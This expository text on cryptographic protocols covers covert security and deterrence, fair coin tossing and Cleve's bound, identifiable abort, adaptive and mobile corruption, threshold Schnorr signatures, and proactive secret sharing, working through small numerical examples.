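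*Efficient Two Party and Multi Party Computation against Covert Adversaries*, by Goyal, Mohassel and Smith, extended the same approach to any number of parties, even if most of them are corrupt. *Black-Box Transformations from Passive to Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, by Damgård, Orlandi and Simkin, extended it to other kinds of protocol with a way to check messages that depend on private inputs. The method is similar to Ishai and colleagues' watchlists. Each of the two real parties divides its input among m imaginary ones. The other real party secretly watches t of these, where t is less than m, and catches any cheating with probability t/m.

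### When cheating doesn't pay

Let G be what a cheater gains over honest behaviour if nobody notices, and L what the cheater loses if somebody does. Under the strong definition, a caught cheater gets only the loss. On average, an attempt brings in (1 − ε)G and costs εL, so cheating doesn't pay if

**εL > (1 − ε)G.**

Asharov and Orlandi state an equivalent condition in *Calling out Cheaters*, which in these terms is ε > G/(G + L). The loss has to exceed the gain when ε = 1/2, but only a ninth of the gain when ε = 0.9. Cheating less often doesn't help the adversary, because it reduces the average gain and the average loss in the same proportion.

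The calculation changes if caught cheaters keep what they learned, as the explicit-cheat definition allows. If the information is all they wanted, they gain G every time, and the condition becomes εL > G. Suppose Ben's data is worth $90,000 to Ana. Her loss if he catches her must exceed these amounts:

| ε | A caught cheater learns nothing | A caught cheater keeps the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | $90,000 | $180,000 |
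| 0.9 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| 0.99 | $909 | $90,909 |

Raising ε from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the first column a lot and the second very little. If cheaters keep the data, the penalty must be larger than the gain to deter them, even when they are certain to be caught.

The condition is hard to apply because Ben usually doesn't know what his data is worth to Ana or how much she values her reputation. In 2025, *Honorific Security*, by Dai, Jiang and colleagues, still described how to choose ε before a run as an open question.

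### Evidence that a third party can check

Suppose Ana is a large company and Ben is one of her customers. If Ben catches her cheating, he may not be able to prove it to anyone else, because he could have faked a convincing record of the run by himself. A judge can't tell whether Ana cheated or Ben is trying to frame her, so Ana might lose nothing more than one customer. Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015), in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*, say that this problem rules out covert protocols in many practical settings.

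In 2012 Asharov and Orlandi proposed covert security with public verifiability, in which an honest party who detects cheating also obtains a certificate that anyone can check. The certificate must identify the cheater without revealing the victim's input, and it must be impossible to forge against an honest party. Each party needs a publicly registered signature key.

Even if Ana signs all her messages, Ben may be unable to prove that she cheated. When he asks her to open a bad circuit, she can stop responding, which leaves him with only a suspicion. Publishing the record could also expose Ben's input, since the key that proves Ana's guilt might also decrypt it.

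Later protocols solve the first problem by making Ana sign before she knows what Ben will check:

1. Ana chooses a short random seed for each circuit. The seed determines everything she should send for that circuit.
2. Through oblivious transfer, Ben obtains the seeds of all the circuits except the one he will evaluate. Ana doesn't find out which one that is.
3. Ana signs the record of her messages for every circuit.
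4. Ben recomputes the messages for the circuits he is checking. If any of them differ, he publishes the signed record and the random numbers that he used in the transfer. Anyone can then recover the seed and repeat his check.

Ana can still refuse to sign, but she can't base that decision on which circuits Ben is checking.

A certificate increases L, so a lower ε may be enough. If Ana would lose only $10,000 of future business with Ben, deterring her from a $90,000 theft takes an ε above 0.9, which means opening all but one of at least 11 circuits. If a public scandal would cost her $100,000, two circuits are enough. Liu, Lai and colleagues write in *Robust Publicly Verifiable Covert Security* that a two-party protocol with public verifiability and ε = 1/2 has an overhead of only 20–40% compared with the best semi-honest protocols based on garbled circuits.

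Researchers have begun to apply covert security to zero-knowledge proofs as well. In *Zero-Knowledge Protocols with PVC Security*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) found that accepting a 93.75% chance of detecting cheating reduced the resources needed for a proof to about 20% of the original.

### Cheaters with little to lose

Deterrence works poorly when a single success is worth more than the cheater could lose. Suppose a failing company has $1 million left and could gain $50 million from one undetected theft. Deterring it requires ε above 50/51, or about 98%, so a protocol that opens all but one circuit would need at least 52 circuits. Lindell's protocol prevents the theft with 40, and authenticated garbling needs only one. Covert security looked much more attractive in 2007, when the comparable malicious protocol needed 680 circuits.

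If a caught cheater loses nothing (L = 0), no detection probability ε below 1 deters cheating. This can happen online, where a caught cheater can switch to a new identity. *Financially Backed Covert Security* (Faust, Hazay and colleagues) therefore has every party pay a deposit before the run, and a judge destroys the deposit of any party proven to have cheated. The judge can be a program on a blockchain, and it needs to recompute only one disputed message, not the whole run. With ε = 0.9, a deposit of just over $10,000 would deter a $90,000 theft. The deposit replaces reputation as what a cheater stands to lose, but setting its size still requires an estimate of the gain from cheating.

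Repeated attempts don't change the condition if the cheater loses L when caught and can't come back. Someone who cheats in every run until caught succeeds (1 − ε)/ε times on average, so the expected gain is G(1 − ε)/ε, which is less than L exactly when εL > (1 − ε)G. But a cheater who can return under a new name loses only the price of the new identity. A single success may be enough for such a cheater, and with ε = 0.9, seven attempts give a better than even chance of at least one.

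The condition also leaves out the victim's losses. Ana may gain little from a medical record whose exposure would ruin Ben. If she cheats anyway and he doesn't notice, she may learn his entire input and choose his output, and punishing her later can't make the record secret again.

Liu, Lai and colleagues respond by limiting what an undetected cheater can gain. In their protocol, each person garbles circuits and evaluates one of the other's, and a secure test checks whether the two results match. A cheater can't make the other person accept a wrong result, and learns at most one extra bit, which is whether the test passed. That bit could still reveal the result of Ben's HIV test. At ε = 0.9, the protocol adds about 10% overhead to an ordinary protocol with public verifiability.

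Dai and colleagues make the opposite trade-off. In their protocol, an outside arbiter examines signed evidence after the run if one party complains. The arbiter identifies a cheater almost with certainty. The protocol ran up to 2.37 times as fast as earlier covert protocols and up to 13.3 times as fast as protocols secure against malicious adversaries. But the cheater may already have the other party's input by the time the arbiter acts, so the penalty has to exceed the whole gain from cheating, as in the second column of the table. The protocol is therefore less suitable for protecting secrets than for computations where the main danger is a wrong result that people can correct afterwards.

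None of these cases contradicts Aumann and Lindell's definition, which covers every adversary with limited computing power, whatever its motives, including one that doesn't mind getting caught. Any attack either achieves nothing that would be impossible in the ideal world or gives the honest parties the promised chance of detecting it. Only the further claim that this chance will deter cheating depends on what the adversary wants and what it could lose. Against an adversary that can't be deterred, a protocol with ε = 0.9 still catches nine attempts out of ten, but an attack it misses may expose everything.

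## Tossing a coin with a party who can quit

Tags and zero-knowledge proofs expose false messages, but they can't force a party to send its next message. A party that sees the result first can therefore keep it from the others. The simplest example is a coin toss, in which nobody has a private input and the parties only want a random bit that none of them controls.

### Blum's toss

Beimel, Omri and Orlov, in *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, describe a protocol that Manuel Blum proposed in the early 1980s for two people on the telephone:

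1. Ana picks a random bit a and sends Ben a commitment to it.
2. Ben picks a random bit b and sends it to Ana.
3. Ana opens her commitment. The result is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

As in the GMW compiler's coin generation, the result is random if both finish and at least one of them is honest. But Ana knows the result after step 2, before Ben does. Suppose she wants a 1 and quits if the result is 0. Ben still needs a result, so he tosses a coin alone, which gives 1 half the time. The chance of a 1 is then 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. The bias, meaning the distance from 1/2, is 1/4.

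Other rules for Ben can be worse. If he counts a hang-up as 0, Ana can always get 0 by hanging up. If he restarts the protocol, she can keep hanging up until she gets the result she wants. If he knew which result she wanted, he could treat a hang-up as a loss for Ana, but then an honest Ana would lose whenever her connection failed.

### Why some moment always favours the quitter

More rounds can reduce the bias but can't remove it. *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* (Cleve, 1986) covers protocols with r rounds in which each party sends one message per round. It shows that if the two parties always agree on the result when both are honest, one of them can cheat to bias the other's result by at least 1/(8r + 2).

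The proof uses each party's backup output, the bit it would choose if the other party fell silent at that moment. Before anyone sends a message, the two backups are independent, so they agree half the time if Ben's is a fair coin. At the end, the backups are the final results, so they always agree. Each message changes only the receiver's backup, and there are 2r messages. The chance of agreement therefore rises from 1/2 to 1 in 2r steps, so at least one step raises it by 1/(4r) or more.

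Suppose that step is a message from Ana, which changes Ben's backup from b to b′. Ana's own backup at that point is a, which she can compute before sending anything. If she wants a 1, she does the following:

- If a is 1, she sends the message and then quits, so Ben outputs b′.
- If a is 0, she quits immediately, so Ben outputs b.

This works because b′ agrees with a more often than b does. She can use the mirror image of this strategy if she wants a 0. Adding up the probabilities gives

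**bias towards 1 + bias towards 0 = Pr[a = b′] − Pr[a = b].**

The right-hand side is the jump in agreement, so at least one of the two strategies has a bias of half the jump, or 1/(8r). Cleve's slightly smaller figure also covers protocols in which Ben's first backup isn't a fair coin. In Blum's protocol, agreement rises from 1/2 to 1 in a single jump when Ana opens her commitment, and half of that jump is the 1/4 she gained.

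*An Optimally Fair Coin Toss* (Moran, Naor and Segev, 2015) points out that no hardness assumption helps, because the attacker only runs the honest program and decides when to stop. Ana doesn't break any encryption, and every message she sends would pass the GMW compiler's checks. Before the protocol starts, she can find the best moment to quit by playing both parts herself many times. A protocol would need at least 137 billion rounds to reduce the bias to 2⁻⁴⁰, the usual target for cut-and-choose.

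The theorem extends to larger groups. If the adversary controls half of the parties, those parties can act together as Ana while the others act as Ben. With an honest majority, the attack fails because the honest parties can finish without the quitters.

The order of messages matters too. If Ana and Ben could announce random bits at the same instant, neither could react to the other's. A trusted service that swaps two messages only after receiving both would have the same effect. Raghuraman and Yang show that swaps between pairs are enough to compute any function fairly when exactly half of the parties are corrupted. If t parties, more than half, are corrupted, each swap has to involve t + 1 parties so that at least one is honest.

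Cleve's theorem also rules out fairness for some functions with private inputs. If Ana and Ben could fairly compute XOR, which is 1 when their bits differ and 0 otherwise, they could each enter a random bit and get a fair coin toss.

### Hiding the decisive round

The parties can reduce the bias by tossing many times and taking the majority. If Ana quits during one of the tosses, Ben replaces that toss and the remaining ones with his own. She has interfered with only one toss, which matters only if the others split evenly. With 101 tosses, the other 100 split evenly about 8% of the time. The bias is of the order of 1/√r, where r is the number of rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

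Cleve and Impagliazzo later proved that no protocol can do better against a quitter with unlimited computing power. This made 1/√r look like the true limit, until Moran and colleagues found a protocol in 2009 whose bias is of the order of 1/r. It assumes limited computing power and a secure oblivious transfer:

1. Ana and Ben run a preliminary computation that picks a secret round i* between 1 and r. It also prepares one bit per round for each of them. Before round i*, all these bits are random and independent. From round i* on, they are all copies of one random bit c, the result.
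2. Neither party sees the bits or i* yet. They hold shares of the bits, with tags that expose false shares, and in each round they exchange the shares that reveal that round's bits.
3. If one party quits, the other outputs the bit it learned in the previous round.

If Ana quits before round i*, Ben outputs a random bit unrelated to anything she has seen. If she quits later, he already has c. She gains only by quitting in round i*, after she has learned c and before he has. She can't recognise that round, because c looks like any other random bit, so her chance of picking it is at most 1/r. Even then, Ben's earlier bit differs from c only half the time, so the bias is at most 1/(2r). Quitting during the preliminary computation doesn't help her, because she has only random shares at that stage.

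The climb in agreement that Cleve identified still occurs, but evenly over the r rounds. A refined version also hides which party learns c first, which cuts the bias to about 1/(4r), roughly twice Cleve's minimum. With 100 rounds, the bias is about 0.25% and the minimum is 0.12%.

Hiding the round is harder in a larger group, because a coalition can compute the backup outputs of many subsets of its members and look for the round in which they start to agree. Beimel and colleagues solved this for cases where fewer than two-thirds of the parties are malicious. With five parties, three of them malicious, their protocol has a bias of about 8/r, but the bias grows extremely fast as the malicious majority widens. According to Raghuraman and Yang, the best possible bias in the general case was still unknown in 2023.

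### Functions that two parties can compute fairly

Two parties can compute some interesting functions with complete fairness, although for two decades cryptographers thought Cleve's theorem ruled this out. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) gives completely fair protocols for AND, OR and the "millionaires' problem" of finding out who is richer.

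Suppose Ana and Ben each have a wealth level from 1 to 6 and want to know whether Ana's is higher. After a preliminary computation, they go through six rounds. Each learns the answer in the round that matches their level and sees a blank in the others. If Ana quits in round k and Ben doesn't have the answer yet, he assumes that her level is k and works out the answer from that.

Suppose Ana is at level 3 and Ben at level 5. Ana learns in round 3 that she isn't richer. If she quits in round 3, 4 or 5, Ben compares the number of that round with his own level and also concludes that she isn't richer. If she waits until round 6, he already has the answer. If their levels are the other way round, Ben learns the answer first. If he then quits, Ana is similarly protected because she assumes that his level is the number of the last round he completed. The number of rounds grows with the number of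 possible levels, so the method would be impractical for exact bank balances.

Cleve's theorem doesn't apply here because these functions can't produce a fair coin toss. XOR can, because Ben can make the result random by entering a random bit, whatever Ana enters. With AND, either of them can force a 0 by entering 0, even if a trusted party computes the result.

But Gordon and colleagues also found functions that contain an XOR and that two parties can still compute fairly, with more rounds. A function contains an XOR if restricting each party to two particular inputs leaves XOR. Asharov later showed that two parties can fairly compute whether one set contains another, but not whether the two sets are equal. If both pick a set at random, neither can change the probability that the equality test gives "yes", so the test amounts to a weighted coin toss. *Complete Characterization of Fairness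 in Secure Two-Party Computation of Boolean Functions* (Asharov, Beimel and colleagues, 2014) then settled which functions with a yes-or-no output allow complete fairness.

For other functions, the parties can accept partial fairness. *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon and Katz, 2008) keeps the fair trusted party as the standard but allows a small chance, 1/p, of telling the real protocol from the ideal one. The coin toss with a secret round meets this definition. Gordon and Katz achieved partial fairness for every function in which at least one party's set of possible inputs or outputs is reasonably small.

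An older technique, gradual release, reveals the output little by little. If Ana quits, she and Ben need a similar amount of computation to work out the rest. This is fair only if their computers are about equally fast. *Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness* (2004) avoids Cleve's limit in a related way, by letting the protocol depend on the adversary's running time.

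### Starting again after an abort

Most protocols for a dishonest majority provide only security with abort, which lets the adversary see its output before deciding whether the honest parties get theirs. Blum's toss meets this definition if Ben outputs nothing when Ana hangs up. A weaker definition lets some honest parties finish while others abort. *Secure multi-party computation without agreement* showed that this kind of relaxation removes the need for a broadcast channel.

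An abort may be only a nuisance if the parties stop there, but people who need the result will usually try again. Suppose Ana has made a secret bid between 0 and 1,023, and Ben may learn only whether it is higher than his own. He enters 511, sees the answer, blocks Ana's output and blames his connection. In the next run he enters 255 or 767, depending on the answer. After ten runs, which Ana sees only as failures, he knows her exact bid. Each run met the definition of security with abort, which covers only one run at a time.

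Even an adversary that doesn't care about the output can keep blocking it. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas note in *Secure Multi-Party Computation with Identifiable Abort* that in efficient protocols like SPDZ, one malicious party can do this without being accused. When a SPDZ tag check fails, the honest parties know that somebody lied, but not who. If they repeat the computation, the same cheater can block it again.

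Identifiable abort requires that after a failed run, all the honest parties name the same corrupted party. They can exclude that party and start again, so t corrupted parties can cause at most t failures. This limits the delay but doesn't make the result fair. In a coin toss, each corrupted party can reject one result by aborting. Three corrupted parties working together can therefore get their preferred side with probability 15/16, since they fail only if four tosses in a row go against them.

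Naming the cheater takes extra work. If Ben says that Carla never sent him a private message and she says she did, Ana can't tell which of them is lying. The GMW compiler avoids such disputes because the parties broadcast their messages and prove them correct in public, but this is slow. Ishai, Ostrovsky and Zikas replaced part of this process with committed random strings that the parties receive before they start. In *Secure Multiparty Computation with Identifiable Abort via Vindicating Release*, Cohen, Doerner and colleagues still describe a substantial performance penalty compared with protocols that abort without naming anyone, and propose a weaker form of identification to reduce it.

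### Protection from a minority or a majority

Protocols that guarantee output avoid all these problems if most parties are honest. However, Ishai, Katz and colleagues (2010) proved in *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* that, for functions in general, no single protocol can both guarantee output against a malicious minority and provide security with abort against a malicious majority.

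If a three-party protocol guarantees output against one malicious party, Ben and Carla must be able to finish if Ana goes silent. If Ben and Carla are both malicious, they can pretend she has gone silent and finish in private while she waits for their next message. They may then be able to compare the results for several choices of input, whereas a trusted party would give them only one result. In the honest-majority version of GMW, they don't need to do this, because their shares are enough to reconstruct Ana's input.

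A compromise is possible if the two limits add up to less than the number of parties. A group of ten can have guaranteed output against three malicious parties and security with abort against six, but raising the first limit to four lowers the second to five. The designer has to decide in advance whether it would be worse for a few parties to block the result or for a large coalition to learn everyone's secrets.

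### Making quitters pay

If a protocol can't stop people from quitting, it can at least make them pay for it. In Bentov and Kumaresan's *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, the parties first compute the output in shared form, so that each holds one "token" and recovering the output takes all of them. They then place deposits that someone else can claim by publishing certain tokens before a deadline. Unclaimed deposits go back to their owners. With three parties and a penalty of $100, the deposits are:

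| Deposit from | Amount | Who can claim it | Tokens required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | $100 | Carla | Ana's, Ben's and Carla's |
| Ben | $100 | Carla | Ana's, Ben's and Carla's |
| Carla | $200 | Ben | Ana's and Ben's |
| Ben | $100 | Ana | Ana's |

The parties claim the deposits from the bottom of the table up. Ana publishes her token and takes $100 from Ben. Ben publishes both tokens and takes $200 from Carla. Carla now knows the output, and she can recover her $200 only by publishing all three tokens, which reveals the output to everyone. If she does, all three break even. If she stays silent, Ana and Ben each end up $100 ahead.

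A party loses its deposit here just by missing the deadline, so no one has to prove that it cheated, as they would in financially backed covert security. But Ana and Ben get money instead of the output, so the penalty has to reflect what the output is worth to them. The deposits also grow with the size of the group. With 100 people, some would have to lock up $9,900 to support a $100 penalty.

The Ethereum blockchain faces a version of Blum's problem. It divides time into epochs of 32 slots, each with a validator assigned to propose a block. Each block also updates a shared random value, called RANDAO, which helps choose the proposers for a later epoch. A proposer can't choose its contribution freely, but it can withhold its block and leave the value unchanged. *Optimal RANDAO Manipulation in Ethereum* (2024) explains that someone who controls the last k slots of an epoch can therefore choose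 among 2ᵏ values. With one slot, they can raise the chance of a preferred outcome from 1/2 to 3/4, as in Blum's toss, and with two slots they can raise it to 15/16.

A proposer who withholds a block loses the reward for it, so manipulation is profitable only if the later slots are worth more. *RANDAO Manipulation in the Presence of MEV* (Alpturer, Hope and Weinberg, 2026) finds that the incentive is stronger when rewards carry over to later blocks or when several consecutive blocks are worth more than the same number of separate ones. It also finds that fining proposers who miss the last slots of an epoch can make honest behaviour the best strategy again. Such a fine would also hit honest proposers whose connections fail during those slots, since the other validators see only a missing block.

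## Guarding a key against fixed, adaptive and mobile corruption

A coin toss is over in minutes, but an organisation may need the same signing key for years. A certification authority, for example, signs the certificates that browsers use to recognise websites, and a thief with its key could impersonate any of those sites. To avoid keeping the key in one place, the authority can split it among ten servers with Shamir's secret sharing, so that any six can sign together and any five learn nothing about it. How much protection this gives depends on when the adversary chooses which servers to corrupt:

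- Static corruption: The adversary chooses before the protocol starts and can't change its mind. Cramer and colleagues consider this a good model of parties who agree in advance to conspire.
- Adaptive corruption: The adversary chooses servers one at a time while the protocol runs, using whatever it has learned so far, as a hacker would. A corrupted server stays corrupted.
- Mobile corruption: The adversary can also leave a server and move to another. The limit applies to the number it controls at any one time, so it may eventually visit all of them.

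A static or adaptive adversary can be either semi-honest or malicious.

### Before and after the draw

Suppose the authority owns 1,000 servers, draws the ten at random and publishes the list. The adversary can corrupt ten servers. If it has to choose them before the draw, the chance that exactly six of them win seats is

**C(10, 6) × C(990, 4) / C(1000, 10) ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹,**

or about 3 in 100 billion. The chance of seven or more is far smaller still. An adversary that chooses after the draw can read the list and take all ten seats with the same budget. Canetti, Feige and colleagues (1996), in *Adaptively Secure Multi-party Computation*, use a similar example to show that a protocol can be secure against static corruption but not against adaptive corruption.

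One remedy is to hide the committee's membership until its work is done. Each server runs a private lottery to determine whether it has a seat. Each winner erases its secrets and then sends a single message, so by the time the adversary can identify it, there is nothing left to steal. The messages contain new shares of the key for the next committee, encrypted with public keys that don't reveal their owners. Gentry and colleagues named this approach YOSO, for "you only speak once", in 2021.

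The adversary can now only guess, so choosing late no longer helps. With a new committee every day for ten years, the chance that ten corrupted servers ever hold six seats is about 1 in 9 million. If the adversary controls 100 of the 1,000 servers, the chance rises to about 38%, so the committees would have to be much larger.

### Explaining messages already sent

Publishing the committee allows a real attack. But even protocols with no known attack can be hard to prove secure against adaptive corruption, because of what the simulator has to do.

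Suppose server 3 sends server 7 an encrypted bit. The simulator doesn't have the bit, so it sends an encryption of 0 instead. This works against a static adversary that has corrupted neither server, because it can't corrupt them later. An adaptive adversary may break into server 3 afterward and expect to find the real message and the random numbers used to encrypt it. If the bit was 1, the simulator needs random numbers that would have encrypted a 1 to the ciphertext it already sent. With ordinary encryption no such numbers exist, because a ciphertext that could mean either 0 or 1 couldn't be decrypted reliably.

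Canetti and colleagues solved this with "non-committing" encryption, in which a few ciphertexts are ambiguous and can be passed off as encryptions of either 0 or 1, depending on which random numbers are revealed. Real users almost never produce one by accident, so decryption works. The simulator can make them deliberately, and they look like any other ciphertext, so it can wait until the adversary breaks in before choosing which bit to claim it encrypted.

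A secret key that the parties use only once has the same property. If server 7 receives 4 and the arithmetic is modulo 11, the message could have been 7 with the key 8 added, or 2 with the key 2 added. BGW's private channels also leave no ciphertext to explain, and BGW is secure against adaptive corruption even if the servers never erase anything. Canetti and colleagues' encryption lets protocols of this kind run over ordinary networks, but it is slow. Even improved versions need public-key operations for every bit of the message, whereas ordinary encryption can use one such operation to set up a key for a long message.

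Adaptive security can also take more rounds. Garg and Polychroniadou write in *Two-Round Adaptively Secure MPC from Indistinguishability Obfuscation* that adaptive security is particularly hard to achieve when the adversary may corrupt any number of parties and the protocol cannot rely on parties erasing data. Before their work, no known protocol for this setting had a fixed number of rounds, even for two semi-honest parties.

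### Relying on erasure

If servers erase the random numbers they used for encryption after every round, an intruder won't find them and the simulator doesn't have to produce plausible values for them. Feldman, and independently Beaver and Haber, proposed this before 1996. Erasure makes ordinary encryption good enough, but only if the data is really gone. Canetti and colleagues point out that operating systems often mark memory as free without clearing it, or save copies in case of a crash.

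Honest servers could also depart from their instructions in ways that are harder to guard against. Suppose a protocol tells each server to publish a random number. A server with a secret bit could instead pick a random starting value, apply one of two functions, f₀ or f₁, depending on the bit, and publish the result. The published number still looks random, but an intruder who later finds the starting value can check which bit the server held. To fake this evidence, a simulator would need a number for which it knows a starting value under each function, and for suitable functions nobody knows how to find one efficiently.

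Canetti and colleagues call such servers "honest-looking", because no outside test can expose them. They show that no non-trivial protocol can be proved adaptively secure with honest-looking servers using the usual kind of simulator, which treats the adversary as a black box. This holds even with perfectly private channels, unless a trusted dealer helps set up the protocol. Such protocols aren't necessarily open to attack. In the example, the published number reveals nothing until somebody breaks in, and the intruder would then find the bit anyway.

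### Threshold signatures in 2025 and 2026

Threshold signatures let several servers sign without ever reassembling the key, and whether a missing proof of adaptive security matters has become a practical question for them. At a NIST workshop in January, Crites (2026) said in *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* that the agency's draft call strongly preferred schemes with proven adaptive security. She noted that a scheme without a proof isn't necessarily insecure, but that a security failure could be catastrophic, for instance by emptying cryptocurrency wallets.

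FROST is a widely used scheme that produces Schnorr signatures. For a secret key x, the public key is gˣ, where g is a fixed public number. The signer picks a random r, computes R = gʳ, and hashes R, the public key and the message to get a challenge c. The signature consists of R and z = r + cx. In FROST, each server holds a Shamir share of x, and g raised to each share is also public.

*A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures* (Crites and Stewart, 2025) describes how an adversary might use these public values. In a toy version, any two of four servers can sign, arithmetic is modulo 11, the key is 7, and the servers hold the shares 6, 5, 4 and 3.

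1. The adversary multiplies the public values of servers 2 and 3 and uses the result as R. The matching r is the sum of their shares, 9, which it doesn't know.
2. It hashes a message of its choice and gets c = 6. The signature it needs is z = 9 + 6 × 7 = 51, or 7 modulo 11.
3. This happens to be 8 times server 2's share, since 8 × 5 = 40, which is also 7 modulo 11. The adversary corrupts server 2 and can sign, although it should need two servers.

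The adversary can work out which server to corrupt without knowing any share, because the right server j satisfies (c + 2) × j = 5 modulo 11. Challenges 2, 3, 6 and 7 correspond to servers 4, 1, 2 and 3. An adversary that chooses a server after seeing the hash would therefore succeed with four of the eleven challenges, compared with only one if it had to choose beforehand.

At realistic sizes, each possible set of corrupted servers still matches exactly one challenge. With ten servers and five corruptions, there are 252 sets but about 2²⁵⁶ challenges, so the attack has almost no chance of working. With 1,000 servers and 500 corruptions, there are far more sets than challenges, and a suitable set will usually exist. The attack is only "plausible" because nobody knows an efficient way to find that set. Crites says the search is equivalent to a well-studied problem in error-correcting codes.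 Researchers have proved many versions of that problem hard, but not quite the ones this attack depends on.

*On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) gives a proof that needs no new assumption if the adversary corrupts at most half as many servers as the scheme is meant to tolerate. For the six-of-ten key, that means two servers instead of five. A common proof method runs the adversary twice with different hash results, and *Round-Efficient Adaptively Secure Threshold Signatures with Rewinding* (2025) explains that this doubles the number of corruptions the proof has to handle. To cover the full number of corruptions, Crites and colleagues assume that a search problem like the one in the attack is hard. They prove it is hard for some group sizes, however much computing power the adversary has.

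The public values cause much the same difficulty as ordinary ciphertexts, because each fits only one secret share. *On the Adaptive Security of Key-Unique Threshold Signatures* (Ciampi, Crites and colleagues, 2025) shows that this rules out many kinds of proof. A designer can mix a second random number into each public value so that it fits many shares, but the servers then usually need extra zero-knowledge proofs to identify a cheating signer.

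Newer schemes avoid some of these compromises. *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) presents a modified FROST that still takes two rounds, identifies cheaters, and is secure against the full number of adaptive corruptions without the new assumption. *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) describes a scheme that needs only the standard assumption behind ordinary Schnorr signatures, but takes a third round. An authority choosing a scheme today can therefore avoid FROST's gap, although a small group gains little from switching if this attack is its only concern.

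### An intruder who moves from server to server

None of these schemes protects the key from an adversary with enough time. If the adversary breaks into a different one of the ten servers each month and copies its share, it has the key after six months, even if the authority cleans each server the next day.

*How To Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced a model of mobile corruption. The adversary has a fixed number of pebbles, and a machine is corrupted while a pebble is on it. The adversary can move the pebbles every round, so it may corrupt every machine at some point. When a pebble leaves, the machine reboots from read-only memory with fresh random numbers. If it kept its old ones, the adversary could predict everything the machine did next.

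Protection in this model requires machines that can erase data, because otherwise the adversary could visit six of them in turn and collect six matching old shares. The machines must also keep exchanging messages, because even a short pause lets the adversary collect shares faster than they change. Ostrovsky and Yung's protocols tolerate only some constant fraction of corrupted machines and add a lot of computation, so they mainly show that protection is possible.

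### Refreshing the shares

*Proactive Secret Sharing*, by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, made the idea more practical in 1995. The servers regularly replace their shares without changing the secret, so the public key stays the same. Suppose the four servers from the toy attack refresh their shares once a week. The shares 6, 5, 4 and 3 lie on the line 7 + 10X modulo 11, whose value at X = 0 is the key.

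1. Each server picks a random line that passes through 0 at X = 0. The four choose 2X, 5X, 9X and 10X.
2. Each server privately sends every other server the value of its line at that server's number. Server 1 sends 4 to server 2, 6 to server 3 and 8 to server 4.
3. Each server adds the values it received, and its own, to its old share. It then erases everything except the result.

The four lines add up to 26X, or 4X modulo 11, so the new shares lie on 7 + 3X:

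| | Server 1 | Server 2 | Server 3 | Server 4 | Value at 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old share | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Update | 4 | 8 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| New share | 10 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Suppose the adversary copies server 1's old share, 6, and a week later steals server 2's new share, 2. The line through these two points gives 10 as the key instead of 7. For every possible key, one old line and one new line fit what the adversary has, so it has learned nothing about the key. For larger thresholds, the servers use random polynomials whose constant term is zero.

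Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. If the servers refresh their shares weekly, the adversary must make all the necessary break-ins within one week instead of five years. A server that the adversary controls during a refresh counts towards the limit in both weeks. In this example, server 1 would see all the other lines, so it could turn any other server's old share into the new one.

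A malicious server could use 3 + 2X instead of 2X, which would change the key to 10. To prevent this, each server publishes g raised to its multiplier. With g = 2 and arithmetic modulo 23, server 1 publishes 2² = 4. Server 3 receives 6 and checks that 2⁶ equals 4³. Both are 64, which is 18 modulo 23. If server 1 had used 3 + 2X, server 3 would have received 9, and 2⁹ is 6 modulo 23, not 18. Server 3 could then publicly accuse server 1, which would have to reveal the number it sent and show that it matches the encrypted message. A false accusation would fail because the revealed number would pass the check.

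Servers also need a way to replace lost shares, or an adversary could destroy the key by deleting them one at a time. If server 4 loses its 8, the others can't send it their shares directly, because it could then compute the key. They first add to their shares the values of a random line that is 0 at X = 4. With the line 2(X − 4), their shares change from 10, 2 and 5 to 4, 9 and 3. Server 4 can extend the line through these new points to get its own 8, but that line's value at 0 is 10 instead of the key, so the server learns nothing about the key.

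Refreshing takes little computation, and ten servers need only 90 private messages a week. The assumptions are harder to satisfy:

| Assumption | What can happen if it fails |
| --- | --- |
| All servers change shares at the same time | Servers with shares from different weeks can't sign together, and old shares remain exposed for longer |
| Every server erases its old share | The adversary collects matching old shares from memory or backups |
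| Each server has a clean state to reboot into | The intruder's software survives, and the number of corrupted servers keeps growing |
| The adversary controls fewer than half of the servers in any week | There may be too few honest servers to recover the key |

An intruder may also steal the private key that a server uses to sign its messages, so the servers replace those keys every period. Each server signs its new public key with its old private key. If an intruder uses the old key to announce a different public key, the other servers see two conflicting announcements, and the administrators know to reboot the affected server.

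### Recovering replicas on a timer

The original PBFT limits the number of faulty replicas over the system's whole life, which becomes less realistic the longer it runs. Castro and Liskov's *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* applies the limit to a short window instead, so any number of replicas may become faulty over the years, as long as fewer than a third do so within the same window.

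A timer reboots each replica regularly, whether or not anyone suspects it, because a corrupted replica can behave correctly until the attacker is ready. After the reboot, the replica checks its data against the others' and replaces any that is out of date or corrupt. It keeps handling requests during this check because it may have been honest all along, and taking it offline could leave the service with too few working replicas. The replicas also change the keys that authenticate their messages and reject messages that use old keys, so an attacker can't save messages from a corrupted replica and use them after it recovers.

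Castro's thesis, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, gives the window as

**Tᵥ = 2Tₖ + Tᵣ,**

where Tₖ is the longest time between key changes and Tᵣ is the longest time from a fault to the end of the recovery that repairs it. Suppose there are four replicas, each recovery takes one minute, and only one replica recovers at a time. Each replica can then recover every four minutes. An attacker who breaks in just after a recovery has about four minutes until the next one and another minute until it finishes. With key changes every 15 seconds, the window is about five and a half minutes. Castro and Liskov found that windows of 2 to 10 minutes had little effect on response times.

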